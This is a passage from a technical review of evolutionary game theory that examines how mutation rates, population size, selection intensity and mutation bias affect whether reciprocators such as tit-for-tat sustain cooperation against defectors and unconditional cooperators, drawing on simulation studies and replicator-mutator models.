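Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) derive a formula for an optimum mutation rate in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, but for a different purpose. They asked whether a population could consist mainly of ALLC players and use reciprocators only as temporary protection. In their finite model, every player starts as ALLC, and then one switches to ALLD. While defectors are present, the offspring of ALLC players adopt a "rescue strategy" with some probability. This mutation stops once the defectors are gone.

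With 100 players, b = 5 and c = 1, TFT was the best of the 16 deterministic memory-1 strategies at restoring ALLC. It resists defectors, and because rare mistakes halve what TFT players earn from each other, ALLC players can displace them afterwards. Win-stay, lose-shift also stops the defectors, but it tends to take over the population itself. Some strategies, including the one that does the opposite of TFT, make matters worse. If the response began only after 25 players were defecting, only TFT could still restore ALLC almost every time.

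Intermediate mutation rates worked best. If too few offspring become TFT players, the defectors win, and if too many do, hardly any ALLC players remain to recover. The second problem disappears if TFT players can mutate back to ALLC after the defectors are gone.

For an infinite population, Pal and colleagues let ALLC players turn into TFT players at a constant rate μ, whether or not defectors are present. Two critical rates separate the possible outcomes:

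μ₁ = b(1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)) + c²/(b − c)

μ₂ = (b − c)/2.

Below μ₁, all three strategies coexist. Between μ₁ and μ₂, ALLD dies out and a stable mixture of ALLC and TFT remains. Above μ₂, only TFT survives. ALLC is most common at μ₁, the lowest rate that eliminates defectors from every mixed population.

With b = 5 and c = 1, μ₁ is about 0.096 and ALLC reaches 78 per cent. The formulas give ALLC a much smaller share when c is closer to b. With b = 1, ALLC can't exceed about 20 per cent at c = 0.7, and its maximum is below 3 per cent at c = 0.95. The range of mutation rates at which ALLC and TFT coexist without defectors also narrows, from 0.095–0.15 at c = 0.7 to 0.0237–0.025 at c = 0.95. These rates are relative to the speed of selection in the model, where a payoff advantage of 1 means growth at rate 1, so they are not directly comparable with u.

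The optimum μ₁ depends only on b and c. TFT players earn less than ALLC players in this model because they retaliate after mistakes. Mutation has to offset this disadvantage, which doesn't shrink as the population grows. The minimum mutation rate can fall as 1/N only where reciprocators and unconditional cooperators earn almost the same and reciprocators are lost mainly through drift.

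## What do simulations that vary mutation and population size show?

Simulations confirm that an intermediate mutation rate can restore cooperation and that larger populations cooperate over a much wider range of rates. They also show that mutation often helps by ending defection sooner rather than by slowing drift. Tkadlec and colleagues varied the mutation rate u in populations of 100 and 200. Nowak extended the work to 1,000 players, and to 100,000 in some simulations.

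### One or two hundred players

In the 2023 simulations, players could use any reactive strategy, and each mutant's p and q were random numbers between 0 and 1. Populations started with random strategies and went through at least a billion updates at a selection intensity β of 10. Tkadlec and colleagues then compared the average cooperation rate, the share of moves that were cooperative.

At u = 0.01, populations of 100 and 200 cooperated at high rates even when c/b was above 0.5, where cooperation fails if mutation is very rare. This benefit appears only at intermediate mutation rates. As u falls from 1, cooperation jumps from near zero to nearly 1 when u is about 0.1, then returns towards zero when u is about 0.0001. Exactly where these changes occur depends on c/b and N. For 100 players, Tkadlec and colleagues found the most cooperation at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03 with reactive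 strategies and between 0.03 and 0.05 with memory-1 strategies.

In simulations of reactive strategies with c/b = 0.5 and N = 100, defectors with q close to 0 and cooperators with p close to 1 dominated at all four mutation rates examined, from 0.0001 to 0.1. The defectors were more common at u = 0.0001 and the cooperators at u = 0.01. The mutation rate thus affected how much time populations spent in each group more than it affected the groups themselves.

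The three-strategy model with c = 0.7 and q = 0.1 has a narrower hump, where about 90 per cent of moves are cooperative. With the full set of reactive strategies, cooperation persisted at lower mutation rates for at least some values of c/b. One likely reason is that mutants in the full set include reciprocators who hardly ever forgive and who replace defectors much more easily than players with q = 0.1 do.

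With memory-1 strategies, the hump was still present at c/b = 0.8. Tkadlec and colleagues also simulated all 65,536 deterministic strategies for players who remember two rounds, with one mistake per thousand moves. They covered costs from 0.05 to 0.95 and mutation rates from 0.00025 to 1, and averaged 35 runs of 100 million generations for each combination. At low cost, populations of 100 cooperated whether mutation was rare or moderately frequent. At intermediate cost, they cooperated only when mutation was moderately frequent, and at very high cost they defected in both cases.

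### Larger populations

If every player meets every other, as in the 2023 study, a population of 100,000 plays five billion repeated games per generation. In Nowak's model, each player picks one random partner per generation, so 100,000 players play only 100,000 games. Each player takes part in two games on average, because others may pick them too. His simulations of costly donation games used memory-1 strategies. Mutants often had cooperation probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and this bias itself helps cooperation.

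A payoff from one or two games depends partly on which partners a player happened to meet. This weakens selection, so β = 10 represents slightly different strengths of selection in the two studies. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) found in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* that limited information can also change how forgiving players become. When players compared their full average payoffs, most of the cooperative strategies that evolved had q below 1 − c/b. When players compared only recent payoffs, most had q below one half, at both b/c = 3 and b/c = 10. In Nowak's simulations, however, raising the number of partners each player picks from 1 to 100 made almost no difference, so the small number of partners is unlikely to explain why his results differ from those of 2023.

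He studied the donation game with c/b = 0.95 most closely. He simulated 100, 500 and 1,000 players at mutation rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, with ten runs of 100 million generations for each setting. At β = 100, populations of 1,000 spent more than 90 per cent of their time in a cooperative state at mutation rates between about 0.0003 and 0.04. For populations of 100, the time spent cooperating peaked at a rate near 0.014, and the peak was much lower and narrower. Above about 0.05, the populations of 1,000 passed the error threshold and spent nearly all their time in states where neither cooperation nor defection predominated.

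To test still larger populations, Nowak set u to 10/N, which gave every population ten mutants per generation. With β = 10, cooperation increased with N up to 100,000, the largest size he tried. At that size, nearly all moves were cooperative when c/b was 0.95, and about 91 per cent were when c/b was 0.99.

In these simulations, the mutation rate u falls as the population size N rises, from 0.1 for 100 players to 0.0001 for 100,000, so they don't isolate the effect of population size. At c/b = 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500, where mutation rates were above 0.004. The highest tolerable rate at this cost is about 0.01 according to the three-strategy estimate, so too many mutants, as well as drift, may have caused cooperation to fail in smaller populations. Stronger selection raises that limit, and at β = 100 even 1,000 players with u = 0.01 sustained cooperation at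 c/b = 0.99.

Comparing populations at the same mutation rate gives clearer evidence that population size matters. With memory-2 strategies, c/b of about 0.95 and u = 0.01, the median cooperation rate was 54 per cent for 100 players and 97 per cent for 1,000. It was 99 per cent for 10,000 players, but at a lower mutation rate of u = 0.001. Nowak also simulated 289 different two-player games, including prisoner's dilemmas that aren't donation games. Memory-1 players reached the highest possible payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas with 1,000 players and u = 0.01, but often failed to reach it with 100 players and u = 0.0001.

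The limit for the donation game lies very close to c/b = 1. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 with ten mutants per generation cooperated at high rates at c/b = 0.997, but cooperation collapsed at 0.998. Just below this limit, some runs kept cooperation and others lost it. These runs started from random strategies and lasted ten million generations. A large population that became cooperative early could have stayed cooperative for the whole run, so a high average doesn't show that it would have recovered from widespread defection.

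### How long cooperation and defection last

The average cooperation rate depends on how long cooperation lasts and how soon it returns. Tkadlec and colleagues argued that mutation improves both, because groups of new reciprocators undermine defection and a few defectors keep reciprocators from drifting towards ALLC. Their test without ALLC supports the idea that drift causes cooperation to collapse at low mutation rates, but it does not show that mutation stops the drift, because a quicker recovery would also raise the average.

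Nowak's measurements of separate spells, all at c/b = 0.95 and β = 10, help tell the two effects apart. He marked the start and end of a spell at different cooperation rates, which kept small fluctuations from splitting one long spell into many short ones.

With 1,000 players and very rare mutation, cooperative spells lasted about 20,000 generations and defective ones about 80,000, so the population cooperated about a fifth of the time. At a mutation rate of u = 0.0003, cooperative spells lengthened to 50,000 generations, which alone would have raised this share to only 38 per cent.

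Shortening defection to a few hundred generations could increase cooperation far more. If defective spells last 300 generations, cooperative spells need to last only 2,700 generations for a population to cooperate 90 per cent of the time. Faster recovery from defection can therefore account for most of the rise in cooperation, even with 1,000 players.

Mutation protected cooperation in this population more than the 2.5-fold increase suggests, because each additional mutant is also another chance for drift to begin. At the lowest simulated rate, u = 0.00001, a population of 1,000 produced one mutant every 100 generations, or about 200 during an average cooperative spell. At u = 0.0003, it produced about 15,000 per spell. If each mutant had been as dangerous as at the lowest rate, the spells would have shrunk to under 700 generations. The effect was weaker in populations of 500. Their cooperative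 spells lasted about 15,000 generations at u = 0.0005, slightly less than at the lowest rate, even though mutants arose fifty times as often.

With 100 players, more mutation only shortened cooperative spells, so any protection was too weak to make up for the additional mutants. This qualifies the explanation that Tkadlec and colleagues gave for their own small populations. Mutation did undermine defection, as they proposed, but at this cost it didn't make cooperation last longer.

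Resistance to drift may still matter in small populations when cooperation costs less, because ALLC then has to drift further before defectors gain. The random behaviour that raised cooperation among 100 players at c/b = 0.6 probably did so by helping the population resist drift, even though players could not copy it.

When mutation was very rare, defection also ended sooner with 1,000 players than with 100. If the measured lengths of defection, 80,000 generations in the larger population and 270,000 in the smaller one, both apply to the lowest mutation rate, then about 800 mutants arrived before defection ended in the larger population and about 270 in the smaller one. Each mutant in the larger population would then have been about a third as likely to end defection, but mutants arrived there ten times as often.

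This decline is much milder than the exponential one for GTFT players with q = 0.1. It is close to what we would see if a mutant's chance fell as 1/√N, the slowest decline that Fudenberg and Imhof's result allows for reciprocators who never forgive. Two population sizes can't establish such a rule, but the figures suggest that nearly unforgiving mutants were the ones that ended defection.

### Why stronger selection can require more mutation

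If drift determined the lowest useful mutation rate, stronger selection should lower that rate or leave it unchanged, because a few defectors would give GTFT players a more effective advantage over ALLC players. In the three-strategy estimate for c/b = 0.95, the minimum rate falls by about half as β rises from 10 to 100, and by about nine tenths as β rises from 100 to 1,000.

Nowak found a change in the opposite direction. With 1,000 players at c/b = 0.95, populations began to spend most of their time cooperating at these rates:

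| Selection intensity (β) | Lowest rate with mostly cooperation | Nu |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | about 0.006 | 6 |

The increase makes sense if this lower limit depends on how quickly a population escapes from defection. Rare reciprocators earn slightly less than the defectors around them, and under strong selection even a slight loss makes others much less likely to imitate them. With c = 0.95 and q = 0.01, a lone GTFT player loses 0.0095 per round by forgiving defectors. A defector who considers this player as a role model switches to GTFT with probability 0.48 at β = 10 and 0.28 at β = 100, but only about 1 in 13,000 at β = 1,000.

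Under such strong selection, reciprocators must either appear in groups large enough to profit from cooperating with each other or forgive even less. Frequent mutation makes both more likely. Nowak similarly explains that stronger selection makes both cooperation and defection harder to leave, so a population needs more mutants to leave defection.

Small populations cooperated least. With 100 players and β = 10,000, they cooperated at most about 15 per cent of the time, whatever the mutation rate. Populations of 1,000 could still reach nearly complete cooperation, but only within a narrow range of high mutation rates.

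Selection can also be too weak to sustain cooperation. At β = 0.1, populations of all three sizes hardly cooperated, because players copied higher and lower earners almost equally often. In simulations of 1,000 players with u = 0.01, average cooperation was highest when β was between about 100 and 1,000, reaching 97 per cent for c/b = 0.95 and 93 per cent for c/b = 0.99.

The lower end of Nowak's cooperative window therefore mainly marks the mutation rate at which defection becomes brief. It does not directly measure the rate needed to hold back drift. The lengths of cooperative spells are better evidence of that rate, although he reported them only at β = 10.

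### Comparing the results in mutants per generation

The two studies are easier to compare using the number of new mutants per generation, Nu. The estimate in the previous section predicts that as population size N changes, the minimum Nu needed to counter drift stays roughly constant, while the mutation rate u that destroys cooperation stays the same.

| Result | N | u | Nu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkadlec and colleagues: best rates, reactive strategies | 100 | 0.01–0.03 | 1–3 |
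| Tkadlec and colleagues: best rates, memory-1 strategies | 100 | 0.03–0.05 | 3–5 |
| Tkadlec and colleagues: mostly GTFT, three strategies, c/b = 0.7 | 100 | 0.025–0.06 | 2.5–6 |
| Nowak: most cooperation, β = 100 | 100 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| Nowak: longest cooperative spells at moderate mutation, β = 10 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Nowak: longest cooperative spells, β = 10 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Nowak: cooperative over 90% of the time, β = 100 | 1,000 | 0.0003–0.04 | 0.3–40 |

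The highest useful mutation rates agree with the prediction. They lie between about 0.03 and 0.06 for both 100 and 1,000 players, so the larger population tolerates about ten times as many mutants per generation. This is the main reason its window is so much wider.

The lowest useful rates are harder to compare because the studies used different measures. Spell length is the only measure available for two population sizes. Cooperative spells were longest at almost the same Nu, 0.25 with 500 players and 0.3 with 1,000, as the 1/N rule predicts. But one population is only twice the size of the other, and the rate that gives the longest spells is not necessarily the lowest useful rate.

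The mutation rate that produces the most cooperation need not scale as 1/N either. Tkadlec and colleagues found it to be around 0.01 for both 100 and 200 players. This rate lies between a lower limit that falls as N grows and an upper limit that doesn't, so it can stay almost constant while the range between the limits widens.

The estimate is less accurate in absolute terms. At c/b = 0.95 it put the required number of mutants at about three per generation, ten times the number at which spell length peaked with 1,000 players. The gap isn't surprising, since the estimate assumed three strategies and a fixed q of 0.01, whereas Nowak's players could use any memory-1 strategy.

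The three-strategy model correctly predicted that raising the mutation rate u would first make cooperation less secure and then more secure. In simulations with 500 and 1,000 players, cooperative spells became shorter and then longer as u rose. But the model also predicts that protection will keep improving until u nears the error threshold, at about 0.05, whereas the simulated spells were longest at rates about a hundred times lower. Above those rates, other processes must have ended cooperation, possibly including invasions by groups of mutants that the model doesn't cover.

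The simulations with u = 10/N extend the evidence to 100,000 players. They show that ten mutants per generation can be enough for forgiving cooperation at that size, even though the mutation rate is only 0.0001, but they don't identify the minimum. Finding out whether one or three mutants would be enough requires varying u while holding N at 10,000 or 100,000.

### Results that point the other way

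Drift can also help reciprocity. Crowley and Sargent (1996), in *Whence tit-for-tat?*, simulated players whose strategies consisted of two interacting rules. No strategy was evolutionarily stable, but TFT could dominate for a time if the population was larger and the players interacted for longer. The key mechanism behind this temporary dominance was drift among strategies that behaved the same way.

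This fits with the fact that defectors can drift towards strategies that cooperators can invade. Preventing all drift could therefore prolong defection as well as cooperation. Crowley and Sargent also concluded that TFT might be important in moderate-sized populations where defectors appear moderately often. This agrees with the idea that reciprocators benefit from having some defectors around.

Some researchers who varied the mutation rate found no benefit from intermediate values. Tkadlec and colleagues list four such studies, all co-written by Nowak. Three cover players who interact in several games at once, players who take turns, and models that combine direct reciprocity with reputation. The fourth, by Willensdorfer and Nowak, is an odd case because, according to its title, mutation can increase average fitness.

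Tkadlec and colleagues point out that these studies were not mainly about mutation and didn't explore parameter values systematically. Many of the simulations also used values that favour cooperation even when mutation is rare. This explanation is plausible because in the three-strategy model with c/b = 0.3, a population of 100 already cooperates about 81 per cent of the time in the rare-mutation limit, which leaves little room for mutation to increase cooperation. But it remains an after-the-fact explanation until somebody runs the same models at higher costs.

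A more recent result seems to contradict the benefit of mutation directly. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, combined evolutionary simulations with reinforcement learning, in which players learn from the rewards of their own past actions. Their test of mutation rates used 100 players and ten fixed strategies, including ALLC, ALLD, TFT and tit-for-two-tats. Players made mistakes in 2 per cent of their moves. Cooperation was highest without any mutation:

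| Mutation rate | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% |
| 0.01 | 81.7% |
| 0.03 | 79.9% |
| 0.05 | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 80.3% |
| 0.2 | 78.2% |
| 0.3 | 75.6% |

The differences at low mutation rates are too small to mean much. Each figure averages only eight runs, and the standard errors of the first two figures, 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points, are several times the difference between those figures. The decline at the highest rates is clearer and agrees with the other studies, since frequent random strategies eventually undermine cooperation.

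The zero-mutation runs also can't show how cooperation fares in the long term. Each run started with a random mixture of all ten strategies and ended with only one. If ALLC or TFT won, no defector could arrive afterwards to exploit it. Drift can still replace reciprocators with unconditional cooperators without mutation, but no new defectors appear to take advantage of the change. The simulations also left little time for a full cycle of drift, invasion and recovery, because they lasted only a few hundred generations and a neutral takeover among 100 players takes roughly 200.

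Li and colleagues tested no positive mutation rate below 0.01, which is within the best range that Tkadlec and colleagues found for reactive strategies. They therefore did not test the lower positive rates at which cooperation collapsed in the 2023 simulations.

Their payoffs were also fairly favourable to cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 2 points and reduced the partner's payoff by 3, while defecting against a defector gained 1 point and reduced the partner's payoff by 4. The cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperating was therefore 2/3 with a cooperating partner and 1/4 with a defecting one, compared with 0.95 in Nowak's main simulations.

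Li and colleagues found no significant effect of population size either. With u = 0.05, between 79 and 83 per cent of moves were cooperative in populations of 20 to 200. These populations are all smaller than those of 500 to 1,000 players in which Nowak first saw cooperative spells recover as mutation increased.

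## Does it matter which mutants arise and how the population is modelled?

The choice of mutants and the population model both matter, sometimes as much as the mutation rate. Models with the same rate can produce mostly cooperation or mostly defection, depending on which strategies the mutants adopt. In the models researchers have compared, the choice of mutants seems to affect the return of cooperation after a collapse more than it affects the drift towards ALLC.

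### Mutation bias and selection

Most models assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with a mutation kernel, a table of the probabilities that each strategy mutates into each of the others.

They began with two strategies, A and B, and very rare mutation. A large population spends more time at A than at B when

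Nβ × (A's payoff advantage in an evenly split population) > ln(μ_AB/μ_BA),

where μ_AB is the probability that an A player mutates into B, and μ_BA is the probability of the reverse. A strong enough mutation bias can therefore cancel any advantage in the game, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. But the bias may have to be enormous. With N = 100, β = 10 and an advantage of 0.01, the left side is 10, so A players would have to mutate into B about 22,000 times as often as B players mutate into A.

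The left side is zero between neutral strategies, so even a small mutation bias matters. If reciprocators mutate into ALLC three times as often as ALLC players mutate into reciprocators, a population with only these two strategies consists of ALLC players three quarters of the time.

A small mutation bias matters much less when defectors are present. In the example with GTFT, ALLC and ALLD, where c = 0.7, q = 0.1, β = 10 and N = 100, the population defects 99.95 per cent of the time when mutation is very rare. GTFT players would have to mutate into ALLC about 2,200 times less often for the population to cooperate half the time.

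### Strategies that differ by one instruction

García and Traulsen then compared two kernels for eight simple strategies. Each strategy has three instructions: what to do first, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. TFT is cooperate, cooperate, defect. Under the uniform kernel, a mutant is equally likely to adopt any of the other seven strategies. Under the "bitwise" kernel, a mutation changes one instruction, so each strategy has three possible mutants.

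With uniform mutation, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. With bitwise mutation, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection intensity, and populations spent less time in full cooperation. The mutation kernel also affected the results of simulations with more frequent mutation.

Bitwise mutation affects both drift and recovery. TFT and ALLC differ in one instruction, so a third of TFT's mutants are ALLC, compared with a seventh under uniform mutation. TFT and ALLD differ in two instructions, so a population of defectors can't produce TFT in a single mutation. One indirect route is through suspicious tit-for-tat, which has to take over by drift before TFT can displace it.

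ALLC can't mutate directly into ALLD either, but this hardly protects it, because two of its three possible mutants defect against ALLC players at least once and so earn more than those players do.

Some kernels produce strange results. When García and Traulsen swapped the positions of two strategies in the mutation network, the most common strategy under strong selection was to defect once and then always cooperate, which was the only strategy that beat all its neighbours.

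### Small and large mutations

Stewart and Plotkin (2015), in *The Evolvability of Cooperation under Local and Non-Local Mutations*, compared mutants that resemble the residents with mutants from anywhere in the set of memory-1 strategies. Local mutations led to a wider range of stable outcomes but made mutual cooperation harder to evolve. Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak had also found less cooperation with local mutations among reactive strategies.

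A reactive strategy (p, q) can do better than ALLD once it is common only if p − q exceeds c/b. If a mutant's p and q are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of meeting this condition is (1 − c/b)²/2, which is about 1 in 22 at c/b = 0.7 and 1 in 800 at 0.95. If mutations are small, an ALLD player can't become such a reciprocator in one step, so defectors have to drift towards higher p first.

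Small mutations also slow the drift towards excessive generosity. If c/b = 0.7 and each neutral takeover raises or lowers q by 0.05, a cooperative population starting from q = 0.1 needs about 32 takeovers on average to reach the limit of 0.3. One or two takeovers are usually enough if new values of q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

But defectors have further to go. The time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance, so in steps of 0.05 they need about 196 takeovers to get from p = 0 to p = 0.7. At c/b = 0.95 they need about 361, while cooperators can drift only as far as q = 0.05 before defectors gain. Small mutations therefore make both cooperation and defection last longer, but they prolong defection more when c/b is high.

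André, in *Evolutionary parsimony*, goes further and assumes that the smallest beneficial mutation always comes first. This rules out most of the complicated equilibria of repeated games. The model also excludes neutral drift, because its population is infinite and mutants can spread only if they do strictly better than the residents. André considers exactly neutral mutants unlikely in nature.

The objection is reasonable for models that depend on exact ties, but in a finite population near ties have almost the same effect. With N = 100 and β = 10, a payoff disadvantage of 0.0005 lowers a mutant's chance of taking over by only about a quarter.

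### Mutants near the extremes

Nowak made large mutations more extreme. In his simulations, each of a mutant's cooperation probabilities is almost 0 with probability α, almost 1 with probability α, and otherwise a random number in between. He used α = 1/3 in most simulations and tested other values on a wide range of two-player games, with N = 1,000, u = 0.01 and β = 10:

| α | Memory-1 strategies | Memory-2 strategies |
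|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | Highest payoff in few games | Highest payoff in few games |
| 0.1 | Highest payoff in many games | Mixed results |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Good results | Good results |
| 0.5 (extremes only) | Poor results | Good results |

Without the bias, mutants rarely come close to TFT. A memory-1 mutant has a 1 in 160,000 chance of having all four probabilities within 0.05 of TFT's. A run of a million generations produces about ten million mutants, so only about 60 would be that close. With α = 1/3, at least one mutant in 81 is practically identical to TFT, or more than 120,000 per run.

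The mutation bias makes near-copies of ALLC and ALLD just as common, so it does not favour cooperation as such. Nowak introduced it to find effective strategies faster. It probably mainly helps cooperation recover from defection, since reciprocators that rarely forgive are the best at replacing defectors. He did not report how α affects the length of cooperative spells, so the bias may also influence drift.

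The poor results at α = 0 do not prove that unbiased mutation fails in the long run. Tkadlec and colleagues found high cooperation with unbiased mutants at intermediate mutation rates, though in smaller populations and much longer runs.

Memory-1 strategies do poorly at α = 0.5 for another reason. Only 16 strategies remain, and none forgives just some defections. Mistakes therefore hurt TFT players, while win-stay, lose-shift loses to defectors when c/b is above one half. Players who remember two rounds can correct mistakes without randomising, so they don't need partial forgiveness.

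Other changes to Nowak's model mattered less. When he let players revise one at a time and compare running averages of their payoffs, memory-2 players across all the games reached 95 per cent of the highest payoff in populations of 100 and 98 per cent in populations of 1,000. The difference between the two population sizes was largest in the prisoner's dilemmas, which Nowak attributes to drift in the smaller population. Letting the game end with probability 0.001 after each round hardly changed the results for memory-1 players. Raising the minimum error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 lowered payoffs in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas, as we would expect if mistakes help ALLC to displace reciprocators.

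### Cycles in infinite populations

Toupo and colleagues also added mutation to their infinite population, in which a small fee for TFT players otherwise leads to defection. They used the replicator-mutator equation

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Qⱼᵢ − xᵢφ,

where xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fⱼ is the payoff of strategy j, Qⱼᵢ is the probability that the offspring of a j player use i, and φ is the average payoff.

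With mutation, the population can cycle indefinitely from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. Toupo and colleagues found such cycles when all three strategies mutated into each other, and also when only one strategy mutated into one other, whichever pair they chose. However low the mutation rate, cycles could arise if the fee was small enough. In one example, ALLD players mutated into ALLC with probability 0.08 and the fee for TFT was 0.04 per round, in a game where mutual cooperation earns 3. Defectors were almost absent except during brief spikes.

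The cycles occur even if the only mutation turns TFT players into ALLC players, which reduces the number of reciprocators. This is probably because the extra ALLC players let defectors spread early, while TFT is still common enough to stop them. Mutation would then prevent a complete collapse without adding reciprocators.

A population's starting mix can determine whether it cycles. For some mutation rates and fees, a population that begins with mostly defectors stays that way, while others settle into a cycle. The infinite-population model makes recovery look easier than it is in a finite population. In the model, TFT can fall to one in a million and grow back, whereas in a population of 1,000 it would have died out and could return only through a new mutant.

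Bladon and colleagues increased the mutation rate in a model with a fee of 0.8 points per ten-round game. When the probability of mutating into each of the other two strategies exceeded about 0.0016, a mixture of all three strategies became stable. Above about 0.005, the alternative state, made up mostly of defectors, disappeared. These thresholds correspond to u of about 0.005 and 0.015 if each mutant's strategy is drawn at random from all three. Near the lower threshold, the mixture was about 53 per cent TFT, 37 per cent ALLC and 10 per cent ALLD.

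### What chance adds

In a finite population, the shares keep fluctuating around this mixture. Bladon and colleagues simulated 10,000 players at a mutation rate where the infinite model settles down, and the share of ALLC kept rising and falling under all four updating rules they tried. Chance repeatedly pushes the population away from the mixture, and the population then spirals back through the same sequence of strategies. With 12,000 players and a probability of 0.01 for each mutation, a cycle took about 125 generations.

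These swings are proportional to 1/√N, so they are a tenth as large in a population a hundred times bigger. Even with about 10,000 players, they can be as large as the strategies' average shares. So a population that is safe from defectors on average may still become vulnerable at times.

In the example with 12,000 players, more than 300 mutants appeared per generation, far more than the few needed to counter neutral drift according to the earlier estimate. The swings persisted because mutation does not remove random fluctuations and the fee keeps driving the population from TFT to ALLC.

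### A mutation threshold on a grid

In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau found that mutation can help TFT in a different way. They placed 16,384 players on a square grid. Each player played 2,000-round games with eight neighbours, then copied the strategy and error rate of the highest scorer nearby. Mutation changed only the error rate.

In simulations that typically started with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, TFT took over the whole grid once the mutation probability exceeded about 0.01 and kept control until it reached about 0.8. As mutation became more frequent, the average error rate of TFT players fell, while those of ALLC and ALLD players hardly changed. Mistakes are especially harmful to TFT players, so those who made fewer were more likely to score highest.

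Mutation therefore helped by making TFT players more reliable, not by supplying new reciprocators or the defectors who hold ALLC back. The threshold of 0.01 resembles the best mutation rates in the other models only by coincidence. The takeover also depended on the grid, and it disappeared when neighbours were drawn at random from the whole population.

Fewer mistakes reduce ALLC's advantage over TFT, but they also bring the two strategies closer to neutrality. The simulations couldn't show whether drift would later allow defectors to return, because no strategy could reappear once it had died out.

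### Which strategies belong in the model?

In 2025, García and Traulsen criticised choosing a few strategies by hand. They consider ALLC, ALLD and TFT a biased set because two of the three cooperate fully with each other, so cooperation is common even without selection. They think a model that includes TFT should also include every other strategy that responds to the partner's last move. Their simulations with all eight such strategies produced somewhat less cooperation.

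They advise researchers to include all strategies of the same complexity, specify what players can do in the situation, and connect the model to observed behaviour. They still see a use for the three-strategy model if researchers check its results against a larger set of strategies.

The set of GTFT, ALLC and ALLD has the same bias. It also makes good reciprocators arise unusually often, because one mutant in three is a GTFT player. If p and q are random, only one mutant in a hundred has p above 0.9 and q below 0.1. But a small set can also make cooperation look harder than it is if it leaves out stricter reciprocators, as this one does.

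The benefit of intermediate mutation rates also appears with larger sets of strategies, but the exact rates are less reliable. For 100 players at c = 0.7, the estimated minimum rate of 0.03 assumes that one third of mutants are defectors. If half were defectors, the same formula would give about 0.02.

Adding strategies doesn't always change the result. García and Traulsen give the example of a group project that players can join or stay out of, and in which they can punish each other. Under strong selection, cooperation was equally common with four and with nine strategies. It collapsed with 24 strategies, which also let players who stayed out punish others and be punished. Whether the extra strategies belong in the model depends on whether people outside the project could punish and be punished.

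### How much do people explore?

In human groups, the counterpart of mutation is exploration, which means trying something without copying a more successful person. Arne Traulsen and colleagues measured exploration among volunteers on a virtual grid in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). Spontaneous changes were more frequent than in many models.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* (2012) reports similar behaviour. The experimenters counted how often players changed their move when all four neighbours had made the same move as they had, leaving no different move to copy. Such changes were common at first and became less frequent, but remained substantial. Players were also more likely to imitate a neighbour when the payoff difference was larger, as the models assume. In *The future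 of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) urge theorists to learn from such experiments, citing the field's focus on low mutation rates as an example.

The observed rate of these changes is lower than u because players who explore sometimes choose the same move again. If they choose between cooperation and defection at random, they switch half the time, so u is twice the observed rate. The best rates that Tkadlec and colleagues found for 100 players, 0.01 to 0.05, would then correspond to one spontaneous switch in every 200 to 40 decisions. Exploration that is easy to notice in an experiment probably corresponds to a u near or above 0.05.

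Smaller groups need more exploration to counter drift. For 20 players at c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the three-strategy estimate gives a minimum u of about 0.15, or one switch in 13 decisions. Cooperation breaks down at a u of about 0.22, or one switch in nine, so only a narrow range of u sustains cooperation.

The comparison also depends on whether spontaneous switches are more like mutations or mistakes. Players in these experiments changed a single move, whereas a mutant in the models adopts a new rule for the whole repeated game. If people soon return to their old behaviour, their switches are closer to mistakes. Frequent mistakes favour ALLC over reciprocators, so spontaneous switches could either protect reciprocity as mutations or undermine it as mistakes.

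*Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (2021) argues that exploration rates that vary over time are more realistic than constant ones. A decline in the rate also matters because a group of 100 might begin with too much exploration for stable cooperation, then pass through the range that protects reciprocators, and finally explore too little to protect them from drift.

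## Can reciprocators be protected without more mutation?

Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can drift into a population of reciprocators only while both earn the same payoff. This tie can break without extra mutation if reciprocators exploit ALLC players, or if some players defect for reasons that nobody copies or inherits, such as illness. Either can keep ALLC out, but other lenient mutants may still drift in.

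### How win-stay, lose-shift keeps ALLC out

Suppose a win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player and an ALLC player are cooperating, and the WSLS player defects by accident. The WSLS player earns b instead of b − c, which is a good payoff, so it keeps defecting while the ALLC player keeps helping. An accidental defection by the ALLC player has the same result, because the WSLS player gets −c, switches to defection, then earns b and keeps defecting.

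The exploitation lasts until one of the two makes another mistake, which restores mutual cooperation, so in a long game the pair spends half its rounds in exploitation and half in mutual cooperation. A lone ALLC player among WSLS players therefore averages b/2 − c, while the residents earn almost b − c. With b = 1 and β = 10, a WSLS player who looks at an ALLC role model copies that player less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the strategies were neutral.

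Two WSLS players recover quickly from the same accident. The player who defected by mistake earns b and defects again, while the other earns −c and switches to defection. Both then earn nothing, so both switch back to cooperation.

This protection depends on mistakes, because without them WSLS and ALLC players always cooperate with each other and are neutral. It also grows with the length of the game. With one mistake per thousand moves, ALLC's disadvantage per round is about 0.01 in games of ten rounds, 0.09 in games of 100 and 0.5 in very long games. Even a disadvantage of 0.01 makes a takeover by ALLC much less likely in a population of 100 at β = 10.

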